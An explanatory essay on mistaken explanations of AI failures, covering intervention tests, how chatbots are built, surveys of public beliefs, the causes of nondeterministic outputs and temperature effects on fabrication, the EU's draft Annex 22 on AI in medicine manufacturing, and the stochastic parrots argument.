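# Wrong explanations of AI failures and their effects on policy and practice

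## What makes an explanation of an AI failure wrong

Many of today's AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on a language model, a trained network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. When one of these systems fails, people explain the failure by saying that the chatbot hallucinated, the data was biased, or the machine went rogue. Lawmakers and engineers choose remedies to fit the explanation. If the explanation is false, the remedy may do nothing, or it may work for a reason nobody has noticed and stop working later.

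Suppose a chatbot plans a trip that sends the traveller to a museum on a Monday, when it is closed. The model may never have learned the opening hours, in which case more training data or a search tool could supply them. Or it may state the hours correctly when asked, but have failed to use them in the plan. More data about museums would then do little, and the fix is to get the model to check its plans against facts it can already produce.

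Models often fail to use facts available to them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that many errors persist even when the model answers the relevant factual questions correctly in isolation. The problem also appeared when models had to choose an action under ordinary real-world constraints. Gemini got 3.6% of these choices wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. A developer who treated every such error as a gap in knowledge would probably leave many of them unfixed.

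### Folk theories and three ways to go wrong

A *folk theory* is an informal explanation of how a technology works that guides how people use or regulate it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the style of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker, so a researcher can hold both an informal and a technical account. Some folk theories began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The idea that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. The phrase became a folk theory when people took it out of that argument and used it as a complete account of what the systems are.

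A folk theory can be good enough, just as many people drive well with only a vague idea of how the gearbox works. Problems arise from a *mechanistically wrong explanation*, which attributes a failure to something that did not cause it, or treats one contributing cause as the only cause.

Naming a false cause is the plainest fault. One of the students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) wrote that hallucination occurs "when tokens get very large". A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and tokens don't swell. (The student may have had very long conversations in mind, which would be a different claim and a testable one.)

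Mistaking one cause for the whole explanation is harder to spot, because the cause is real. Suppose a chatbot is asked who the prime minister is and names last year's, and someone explains that its training data ended too early. That is true, but if the chatbot also had a search tool and didn't use it, newer training data will fix this one answer and the chatbot will be out of date again after the next election.

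Some descriptions of a model are at the wrong level to explain a failure. "It only predicts the next token" is true of the museum error, but it is also true of every correct answer the same model gives, so it can't explain why this one was wrong. A list of the electrical currents in the chip would have the same defect. Such descriptions can be true, but they become wrong explanations when someone offers them as the reason for a particular failure.

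### The intervention test

An *intervention test* can help distinguish a real cause of an AI failure from a plausible one. It involves changing the proposed cause, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the failure changes. The test is based on a principle that the philosopher James Woodward describes in *Causation and Manipulability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023): if one thing causes another, manipulating the first in the right way should change the second.

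The standard everyday example is a barometer. Its needle drops before a storm, and a person who had only ever watched might conclude that the needle brings the storm on. So push the needle down by hand. No storm comes, because air pressure was driving both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference between seeing and setting, in which do(...) marks a value that someone has imposed from outside:

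P(storm | needle low) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

The first half describes a correlation, and the second describes the absence of a causal effect. The effect of setting a suspected cause to *x* rather than *x′* is the outcome under do(*x*) minus the outcome under do(*x′*), with the background circumstances *B* held the same. This effect can change with *B*.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining "in the right way". Woodward lists four conditions, which can be applied to the barometer. First, the hand alone must set the needle. Second, the hand must not influence the weather except through the needle. Third, whatever moves the hand must not also influence the weather by another route. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before moving the needle, the needle will still predict storms. Fourth, the other causes of storms must stay as they were. The second condition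 is best known from drug trials, where patients may recover because someone handed them a pill, even if the drug in it does nothing.

The same trap waits for anyone testing a chatbot. Paste the museum's opening hours into the request, and suppose the plan improves. That looks like proof that the model lacked the hours. But the pasted text did two things at once. It supplied a fact, and it drew attention to the whole matter of opening days. A fairer comparison would add only an instruction to check that everything is open, with no hours in it. If the plan improves just as much, missing knowledge was not the cause. (Either version needs many runs, since a chatbot's answers vary.)

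A false cause fails the test because changing it does not change the failure. Ross and Woodward (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, use the old example of a man who explains his failure to get pregnant by the birth control pills he takes. He would not get pregnant without the pills either. A partial cause is harder to catch because changing it does change the failure. It shows up as partial when some of the failure remains or when changing something else works as well, so a tester has to vary the rival candidates before calling anything *the* cause. With a description at the wrong level, there is often no useful change to make. For example, nobody can switch off next-token prediction and still have the chatbot. Ross and Woodward require an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and "it only predicts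 tokens" answers hardly any that a person choosing a repair would ask.

Philosophers disagree about which level of detail an explanation should use. Elliott Sober has argued that adding low-level detail never harms an explanation; at worst, it explains too much. Michael Strevens would leave out whatever makes no difference to the event, so if the question is whether a window broke, the explanation can omit the exact pattern of the cracks. Critics of Woodward's approach object that it must always favour the lowest level, since finer detail answers more what-if questions, but Woodward disputes this. Someone repairing a model has a narrower interest than the philosophers, because they need a cause that somebody can change, and a complete list of the model's internal numbers would not identify one.

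The test also counts omissions as causes. A missing safeguard can cause an accident, just as a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death. An explanation can also hold over one range and fail outside it, as the law relating a spring's stretch to its pull fails when someone stretches the spring too far. Some interventions can't be carried out in practice. Outsiders, for example, cannot retrain a company's model on different data to see what happens. A claim about the training data can still be true, just as the moon causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon, but the claim has to rest on indirect evidence.

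### How a deployed system is built

A tester can change one cause and hold the others fixed only if they know what the others are. Most explanations of a chatbot leave out some of its parts.

Developers start with *pretraining*. They give a network an enormous quantity of text and have it assign probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. Its score at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half scores about 0.7 and one in a hundred scores about 4.6. Developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average score. The resulting model approximates how likely any continuation is, given the preceding text, rather than storing a table of finished answers.

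*Post-training* is the training that follows the first stage of text prediction. It uses examples, human preferences or rewards to change the same weights. In one common form, people compare candidate answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Most production models have had some post-training, so users rarely interact with the raw text predictor. When training ends, developers freeze the weights, so ordinary use does not change them.

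When a user types a question, the model returns a probability for every possible next token. Separate code picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable token. The system appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The product is built around this. Its makers add standing instructions that the user may never see, and often filters that block certain inputs or outputs. With *retrieval*, the product fetches documents and places them in the model's input. This alone can change results considerably. Lin cites a 2024 study in which retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, by 33% to 49% relative to the same model without it. With *tools*, the product treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching the web or running a program. An *agent*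 is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its output becomes actions and the results of those actions become its next input.

The museum error could have many causes. The hours may never have appeared in the training text. The sampling code may have picked an unlikely token early on, and the rest of the plan followed from it. Retrieval may have fetched last summer's page, or a search may have failed and the model generated the hours without a source. Each cause requires a different change.

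Lin organizes these ideas around four distinctions that together identify many bad explanations. One separates the training objective from the deployed system. Lin uses two medical trials to illustrate the role of what surrounds a model. In the first, from 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above physicians using conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone beat that control group by 16 points. A later trial used the same cases and scoring method, but the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin's reading is that the workflow changed and the model did not. This compares two separate trials, so it is a weaker test than Woodward would want, but it gives some support to that interpretation.

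Lin also distinguishes between the distribution a model has learned and any particular sample from it. A bad answer is one sample, and readers can't tell from a single screenshot whether the model usually answers that question this way, happened to draw an unusual answer, or was affected by a setting the product's makers chose.

People use "memory" for three different things, which Lin distinguishes. *Parametric* memory is the information that training stored in the weights, in compressed and lossy form. *Contextual* memory is the text currently in the model's input, which has a limited size. *External* memory is whatever the product stores elsewhere, such as logs and user profiles, and inserts into the input when it seems relevant. If a chatbot "forgot" a customer's instruction, it may have run out of room in its context, or its developers may never have built external storage for instructions.

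Lin's remaining distinction is between competence and agency. Doing a task well does not show that a system has beliefs and intentions, and fluent writing is poor evidence for them. Lin is less consistent here than elsewhere. The article states flatly that these systems lack human-like understanding and consciousness, then concludes that its framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand. The weaker claim is enough for judging explanations of failures, because anyone who cites a system's intentions as the cause should still give some evidence beyond the tone of its prose.

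From these distinctions Lin derives six misconceptions, each with something true in it.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Pretraining consists of next-token prediction | Post-training, tools and the loop around the model |
| They are the average of the internet | They learn a distribution from a vast body of text | Prompts and sampling settings shape which part of it a user sees |
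| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, and context has a limit | Products may store information separately and reinsert it |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist, and makers can sometimes remove them | Post-training rewrites the weights that hold knowledge and skill |
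| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They handle many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence at a task is not evidence of agency, and lack of a human-like mind does not make competence trivial |

Lin's article is a conceptual essay with no data of its own, though it finds traces of most of the six in academic publishers' rules on AI. Its best-documented example concerns the supposed removable filter. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, refuses political questions or gives the party line. In the official app, filters on the company's servers also interrupt or overwrite some answers. Removing those filters doesn't end the censorship, because part of the behaviour comes from the weights. Independent groups reduced the refusals by training the model further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and it kept its reasoning ability. This applied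 the intervention test to a real system, which was possible only because the weights were public. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell which refusals come from the weights and which from a filter.

### What people believe

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighting the sample to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the full dataset, which the pollsters released. Of those polled, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Asked to choose what happens when a chatbot answers, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% said it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background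 writes each reply.

Regular chatbot users answered that question practically the same way as everyone else, with 27% choosing next-word guessing and 44% choosing the database. On how AI learns to write, 39% knew that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules. Frequent users were more likely than non-users to get this question right, and college graduates were more likely to than people without degrees. About half (51%) knew that AI can make things up. Non-users did slightly better than users on that question, 52% to 49%, but the gap is within the poll's margin of error.

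The 28% figure needs careful reading, because the answer the pollsters counted as correct becomes the first misconception in Lin's table when treated as the full story. A respondent who picked it might use it to explain every failure. The database answer is wrong about the model, but many products do look things up before they reply. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether a belief is a misconception depends on the tool, the date and the subscription. For example, expecting ChatGPT to run code was an error for most users in early 2023 but became correct when OpenAI made the feature standard.

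O'Brien and colleagues gathered possible misconceptions with about 45 software engineering researchers at a 2024 workshop, then looked for signs of them in 500 programming conversations with a chatbot that had no web access and could not run code. Users seemed to expect it to do both, though the researchers acknowledge that some may just have been checking whether it could. They also give anecdotes about colleagues, one of whom believed that uploading a data file to a university's chatbot would stop it hallucinating about that data.

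Surveys with fixed answers can't show how people arrive at such ideas. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople, who had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what to expect of it. They built these theories from terms like "machine learning", their own experience with chatbots, and analogies to familiar objects, and the theories shaped how they used chatbots.

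Wrong explanations sometimes affect whether people use AI at all. For *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) held two focus groups with 24 German university students about AI errors in political information. Most had never used AI for that purpose, but they had vivid ideas about what would go wrong. They attributed errors to natural technical limits or to users' mistakes, and they avoided using it. Knor notes that people who avoid AI never see the evidence that might correct them. The study is a small pilot and its analysis rests on field notes, so it shows that this pattern exists but not how common it is. In the poll, regular users believed in the database about as often as everyone else, which is a reason to doubt that using AI would be enough to correct people's ideas about it.

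Teaching might correct wrong explanations of AI failures. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 52 of 63 students offered a cause for hallucination, including a database search gone wrong, a bug in the code, and the view that models "cant think". In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) tried to change explanations like these by having first-year computing students in Finland train a tiny language model in a web browser as homework. They asked the students before and after why language models produce incorrect or strange text. Among the 162 students who completed both rounds, mentions of misconceptions, such as a failed web search or a bad translation from English to Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62, or from 13% of students to 38%.

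That is a large shift for one homework task, but Pope and Tedre describe no comparison group, and some of it may come from answering the same question twice. It is less clear whether the new explanations are better. A failed web search can indeed spoil a chatbot's answer if the chatbot searches the web. "The training data set is too small", a kind of answer students often gave afterwards, is a sound diagnosis of the model they had just trained, which had a few million weights and only a few minutes of training. It would be the wrong diagnosis for a commercial chatbot that can give the museum's opening hours correctly but still plans the visit for Monday, when the museum is closed.

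## Varying answers blamed on randomness

A person who asks a chatbot twice to plan the same museum trip may be told to go on Monday the first time and Tuesday the second. People often explain this by saying that AI is random, and they distrust it for the same reason. The obvious remedy seems to be setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness and make the system dependable. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) calls this remedy the "conventional wisdom" for businesses that want factual answers about their documents.

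There are good reasons for this view. The code that picks each token draws random numbers, and one unlucky pick early in an answer can spoil the rest. Varying answers also make a system hard to test, because when a fault appears one day and not the next, an engineer can't easily tell whether anyone has fixed it.

### What the temperature setting does

A language model gives every possible next token a score, *z*. The sampling code turns these scores into probabilities with the following formula, in which *T* is the temperature:

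p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by *T* doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (after rounding). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the top-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the top-scoring token.

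Changing the temperature never changes the order in which the model ranks the tokens. Suppose the three tokens are Tuesday, Monday and Sunday, the question is which day the museum closes, and the model wrongly gives Tuesday the highest probability. The right answer, Monday, comes up 24% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at 0.5. At zero it never comes up, so the chatbot is perfectly consistent and always wrong. If the model had ranked Monday first, a temperature of zero would have removed the errors. Whether lowering the temperature improves accuracy therefore depends on whether the top-ranked token is a good one.

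Zero temperature also does not always produce the most probable complete answer. Suppose an answer can start with A (60%) or B (40%). If A leads to two equally likely endings, each of those complete answers has a probability of 30%. B has only one possible ending, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. Zero temperature still picks A, because it takes the most probable token at each step.

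### The usual expert explanation

Language models often give different answers to the same question even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that this happens both in commercial services and when people run open-source software on their own machines.

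Engineers had an explanation for this, and it is more sophisticated than "AI is random". Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and round off their results. A chip that keeps three significant digits, for example, would add 1230 and 23.4 and store 1250 rather than 1253.4. Real chips keep more digits than that, but they have the same problem, and it means that the order of an addition can change the total:

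(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first version, 0.1 is too small to register beside 10^20 and disappears. The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. When He took eight numbers that should add up to zero and shuffled them 10,000 times, the computer produced 102 different totals.

According to the usual account, parallel computing causes the variation. When many parts of a chip add to a running total as soon as they finish, the order of addition depends on which part finishes first, which nobody controls. The model's scores therefore differ slightly on each run. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from different text.

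Thinking Machines Lab found this account in a research preprint and in several online discussions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, admitted that he had been led to believe it "like many others" and accepted the lab's correction. The individual facts in the account are true, but it connects them wrongly, which makes it a good example of a folk theory among experts.

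The first evidence He offers is a program of a few lines that multiplies the same two large grids of random numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and compares the results. They are identical to the last bit, even though the chip works in parallel and rounds throughout. Some GPU operations let parts of the chip update a total in no fixed order, but programmers have found ways to avoid most of these operations with little loss of speed. The calculation that produces a language model's scores usually doesn't use any of them.

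### Other people's requests

The order of the additions changes from one run to the next because the number of requests the server handles together varies. Servers group requests from different users into batches to make better use of the chip. When a batch is large, each part of the chip can compute one request's whole sum. When a batch is small, this would leave some parts idle, so the software splits a single long sum among several parts and then combines the subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, so the rounding comes out differently.

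So a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. The load changes only the arithmetic, and no information leaks from one person's request into another's. He demonstrated this by multiplying a single row of numbers by a grid, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each version gave the same result every time it was repeated. The lab expects the same effect on processors other than GPUs.

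A system is deterministic if identical input always produces identical output, so whether it qualifies depends on what counts as the input. If the input is everything the server receives at that moment, the server is deterministic. But each user sees only their own request, so the effects of other traffic look random to them.

To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common of them appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while eight had "New York City". (Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.)

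The lab then replaced the routines that add up long lists of numbers with versions that always split the work the same way. Depending on the load, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 one time and into different groups the next. The replacement always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This is close to a textbook intervention test, because the repaired system still rounded its numbers, worked in parallel, and ran the same model on the same prompt. If a race between parts of the chip had been the cause, the variation should have continued after the repair. The demonstration used one prompt and one model, and the lab was testing its own fix, but others have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers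 of SGLang, a program for running language models, built the repair into their software. They too name varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also alter a model's responses considerably, even when the software always picks the most likely token. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A small rounding difference early in the chain can change the steps that follow and whether the final answer is right. A system that always gives the same output on its current hardware may therefore give a different one after an upgrade.

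Making answers repeatable also takes more time. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the lab's improved version, about 60% longer. The lab had not put much effort into making its version faster.

Why would anybody pay for that? One answer comes from reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Typically one program generates the answers and another calculates how to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, they are in effect working with slightly different models. In the lab's experiment on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly once the two programs agreed to the last bit. (It also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction, so exact agreement was not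 the only way out.)

He complains that engineers leave small numerical differences unfixed because the systems are "already 'probabilistic'." This may be the main harm done by the usual explanation, which made the variation seem unavoidable on parallel chips when programmers could remove it.

### Repeatable and wrong

If a company sets the temperature to zero and installs the repair, it will get the same answer each time it asks the same question. The answers aren't necessarily better, though. Roig's study is the largest attempt to measure how temperature affects them.

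Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company with an interest in how businesses use these systems, and developed the testing method in earlier work. Another firm, Signal65, donated the computing time. The method uses templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so the right answer to every question is known in advance and a program can mark the answers. Some questions are traps that ask about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. A specific answer to a question about a nonexistent person must be a *fabrication*, a specific false statement with no true basis.

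The study tested 35 models with downloadable weights at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. Roig also varied the length of the documents and the make of chip, which gave 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature of zero produced the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%). On the trap questions, a higher temperature produced the least fabrication in 48 (53%). Roig concludes that following the advice to "just set temperature to zero" can increase fabrication for most models.

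That conclusion is too strong, because Roig compared one temperature setting with three. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would be best about a quarter of the time, so one of the three higher settings would be best in about 75% of cases. The actual figure was only 53%, so zero did better than chance on fabrication as well as on accuracy. Many models also appear several times among the 90 combinations, so these represent fewer than 90 models. A fairer reading is that zero is a reasonable default, but the choice of temperature makes little difference. For most models, overall accuracy at the best temperature was no more than about three percentage points above accuracy at the worst.

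Other changes made far more difference. At temperature zero, with about 32,000 tokens of documents and the same make of chip, GLM 4.5 fabricated answers to 1.6% of the trap questions and DeepSeek V3 to 28.9%. Increasing the documents from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens raised GLM 4.6's fabrication rate from 7% to 70%, even at whichever temperature suited it best. Under the intervention test, the choice of model and the amount of text therefore matter a great deal to fabrication, and randomness in picking tokens matters very little.

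Roig also tested Qwen3-235B, the model that Thinking Machines Lab made perfectly repeatable. At temperature zero, it fabricated answers to about 23% of the trap questions. The lab's fix would make the model give the same fabricated answer each time it was asked the same question. There is no reason to expect the fix to lower the 23% figure, because it keeps the order of additions constant without changing the model's weights.

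Removing the randomness clearly worsened one problem, in which models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. With 128,000 tokens of documents, the small model Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rate was 48 times as high at zero, though still only 2.6%. Eight of the ten models with a noticeable problem improved at every step up in temperature. Roig's explanation is that once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, a system that always picks the most probable token keeps repeating, whereas an occasional less likely token breaks the loop. Roig did not test this mechanism separately, but the steady improvement fits it.

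Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025, when some of the models were already old, and did not test commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's best systems. But the distinction between consistency and accuracy follows from the formula, not from those rates, since temperature can't change which token the model ranks first.

### The European rule for medicines factories

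European regulators have drafted a rule that depends on this distinction. Companies that make medicines for the European market must follow *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), a set of guidelines for running a factory and proving that its products are sound. On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of the guidelines that covers AI. According to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates.

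PIC/S's *Annex 22* concerns "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows models that "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". Models with "a probabilistic output", which might give different outputs for the same input, should not be used in critical applications. The next paragraph, which begins "Following the above", excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications. Factories could still use them for non-critical work, as long as a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

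The regulators argue that language models are unsuitable for critical uses because those uses need identical outputs, which the models may not provide. Two months after the consultation opened, Thinking Machines Lab got a language model to give identical outputs 1,000 times out of 1,000. Such a model arguably counts as deterministic under the draft's own definition. The draft would still exclude it, because it excludes language models by name, even though the stated reason for the exclusion would no longer apply.

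A model would still fabricate without the random choice of tokens, because that tendency comes from training. One that summarises the records of a production batch might insert a temperature reading nobody took. If it does this on one run in five, somebody who runs it twice has a chance of noticing, but if it does so every time, a second run will appear to confirm the reading.

The word "probabilistic" is also ambiguous. An ordinary image classifier that inspects vials may assign a probability of 0.93 to "reject", which is a probabilistic output in one sense, and the draft elsewhere calls for factories to log such confidence scores. But the classifier can give 0.93 for the same picture every time. A language model can likewise give the same probabilities for the same text, because the random draw comes afterwards. The classifier may also run on the same sort of chip as a language model, with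 the same rounding. If its software changes the order of its sums as the load changes, a vial very close to the threshold could pass in one batch and fail in another. Read strictly, the "identical outputs" rule might therefore exclude some of the systems that the drafters meant to allow.

Identical outputs also would not protect a factory from a model that is consistently wrong. The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of production problems, and at one site it rated every problem medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products. This site did packaging, so its problem reports lacked words such as "sterile", and the tool rated them lower. Some of these problems should have been rated high risk, but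 staff approved each rating because it looked plausible by itself. They found the fault only when they compared several months of ratings across sites.

### The case for demanding repeatability

The regulators still have good reasons to care about repeatability. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes validation, the formal process of showing that a system does its job, as a claim about continuity. A factory's test results remain meaningful only if the system it later relies on is sufficiently like the one it tested.

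A system is much easier to check when the same input always produces the same output. An inspector who doubts a past decision can rerun the system on the same data and reproduce it. A factory can rerun a fixed set of inputs every week, and any difference in the outputs means that something has changed. When outputs vary anyway, a real change can be hard to tell apart from the usual variation, and finding it takes many runs and some statistics.

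The text also requires more than repeatability. Factories must test models on representative data that the developers have not used in training, and must set the pass mark before testing begins. A model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Factories should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess when its confidence is low. They must then watch for changes in performance and in the kind of data coming in. A deterministic model that regularly invented readings ought to fail these tests. On this reading, a model must give identical outputs before the later evidence is worth collecting.

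That supports the demand for repeatability more than it supports excluding language models. If a model can meet the entry requirement, the natural next step is to test it. Drapeau also points out that drug makers already validate things that vary, such as biological assays, whose results differ somewhat from one run to the next. They measure the variation, set limits on it and monitor it. They handle human operators similarly, through training and supervision, since nobody expects a person to give the same answer every day. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, made a related complaint during the consultation. Its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* argues that the draft may not be truly risk-based, because it appears to sort AI into two classes.

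Drapeau nonetheless sees serious obstacles to using language models under the draft, and they make a better case for caution than varying output does. A factory that buys access to a commercial model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include its test questions. When asked to explain a decision, the model generates more text, which may not describe the calculation behind the decision. The model can assign a high probability to a token even when the resulting statement is false, so "undecided" may fail to appear when the factory most needs it. The supplier may also change the model without the factory knowing. Repeatable output would help the factory notice such a change if it reran its checks, but it wouldn't solve the other problems.

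At least one of the people responsible for the draft seems to have had such reasons in mind. Ib Alstrup, an inspector at the Danish Medicines Agency whose team is working on the annex, spoke about it at a conference in December 2025. According to an unofficial summary by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*, he objected that language models confidently give incorrect information and that their training leads them to answer instead of admitting uncertainty. These objections concern wrong answers, but the published draft justifies the exclusion on the grounds that answers vary.

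The difference matters because each reason calls for a different remedy. A supplier who reads the draft could reasonably conclude that variation is the obstacle, pay to remove it and present the result as fit for critical work. A supplier who has heard Alstrup's reasons would have to show how often the model fabricates and how the factory would catch it. In April 2026, according to Drapeau, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality staff, a failure that identical output on every run would not have prevented.

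### Second thoughts at EMA

EMA has been reconsidering the exclusion. The consultation ran until October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the minutes of a February 2026 meeting published by EMA (2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, described the choice in an interview for O'Connell's (2026) *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. The drafters were deciding whether to assess a model by its effect on product quality and patient safety, and by how a factory could reduce the risks, rather than by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic.

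Alstrup had set out three options: keep the ban, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards. As Alstrup acknowledged, human reviewers are known to become less vigilant when the material they are checking is nearly always right. A more accurate model could make this worse.

EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a day of expert presentations and then a closed session for the drafters. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions put to the experts. One was how far safeguards can "reliably prevent, detect, or contain hallucinations, incorrect recommendations, or fabricated data". Another was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. A factory could make every AI output identical without answering either question.

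EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the Commission. When Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November 2026, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft that included the "identical outputs" test and excluded language models.

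## Puzzle failures blamed on autocomplete

When a chatbot gets a children's puzzle wrong, people often explain that it is only autocomplete, a bigger version of the phone feature that suggests the next word. In this view, the fault lies in the model itself rather than in the code that picks each token, as the randomness explanation had it. The model learned to predict text, the explanation goes, so it can't plan or reason, and its right answers only echo what people have written. Anyone who believes this has little reason to look for a fix, and would sensibly keep language models away from tasks that take several steps of thought and wait for a different technology.

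### What the parrot argument claimed

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known academic version of this idea. The University of Washington's UW News presented the paper as a warning about racism and environmental damage.

The parrot argument starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A model's training text contains only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. Readers overlook this because people understand one another by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do it automatically, even when there is no speaker. Readers therefore supply much of the coherence they find in a model's text. On this account, a language model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine.

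Bender and colleagues also cited evidence that models of the time did well on comprehension tests by relying on accidental clues in the questions. Researchers discovered this by removing the clues.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made a strong claim that language models lack understanding, and people who now use "stochastic parrot" as a verdict on all language models are repeating that claim. But Bender and colleagues were writing before ChatGPT, about models such as BERT and GPT-3, and their main concern was what happens when readers take fluent text for meaningful text. They did not use the phrase to explain particular mistakes.

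Some specialists do attribute failures to the training objective. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research that traces weaknesses such as poor working memory partly to next-token prediction, which may favour completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. It also lists other possible causes, including the way a network spreads its attention over a long input, errors inherited from human writing, and post-training. It is reasonable to hypothesise that the training objective is one of several causes, but the popular explanation treats it as the only one.

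### Predicting text and planning

The weak point is the inference from how a model was trained to what it can do. For any text, the probability of the whole can be split into a chain of next-token predictions:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × ...

Any text can be split into a sequence of tokens, whoever wrote it. A chess champion's analysis of a game can be split this way, even though the champion thought many moves ahead. Producing text one token at a time therefore doesn't show how much planning went into each token. The network's size and design do limit how much it can compute, but nobody can work out that limit from the word "prediction".

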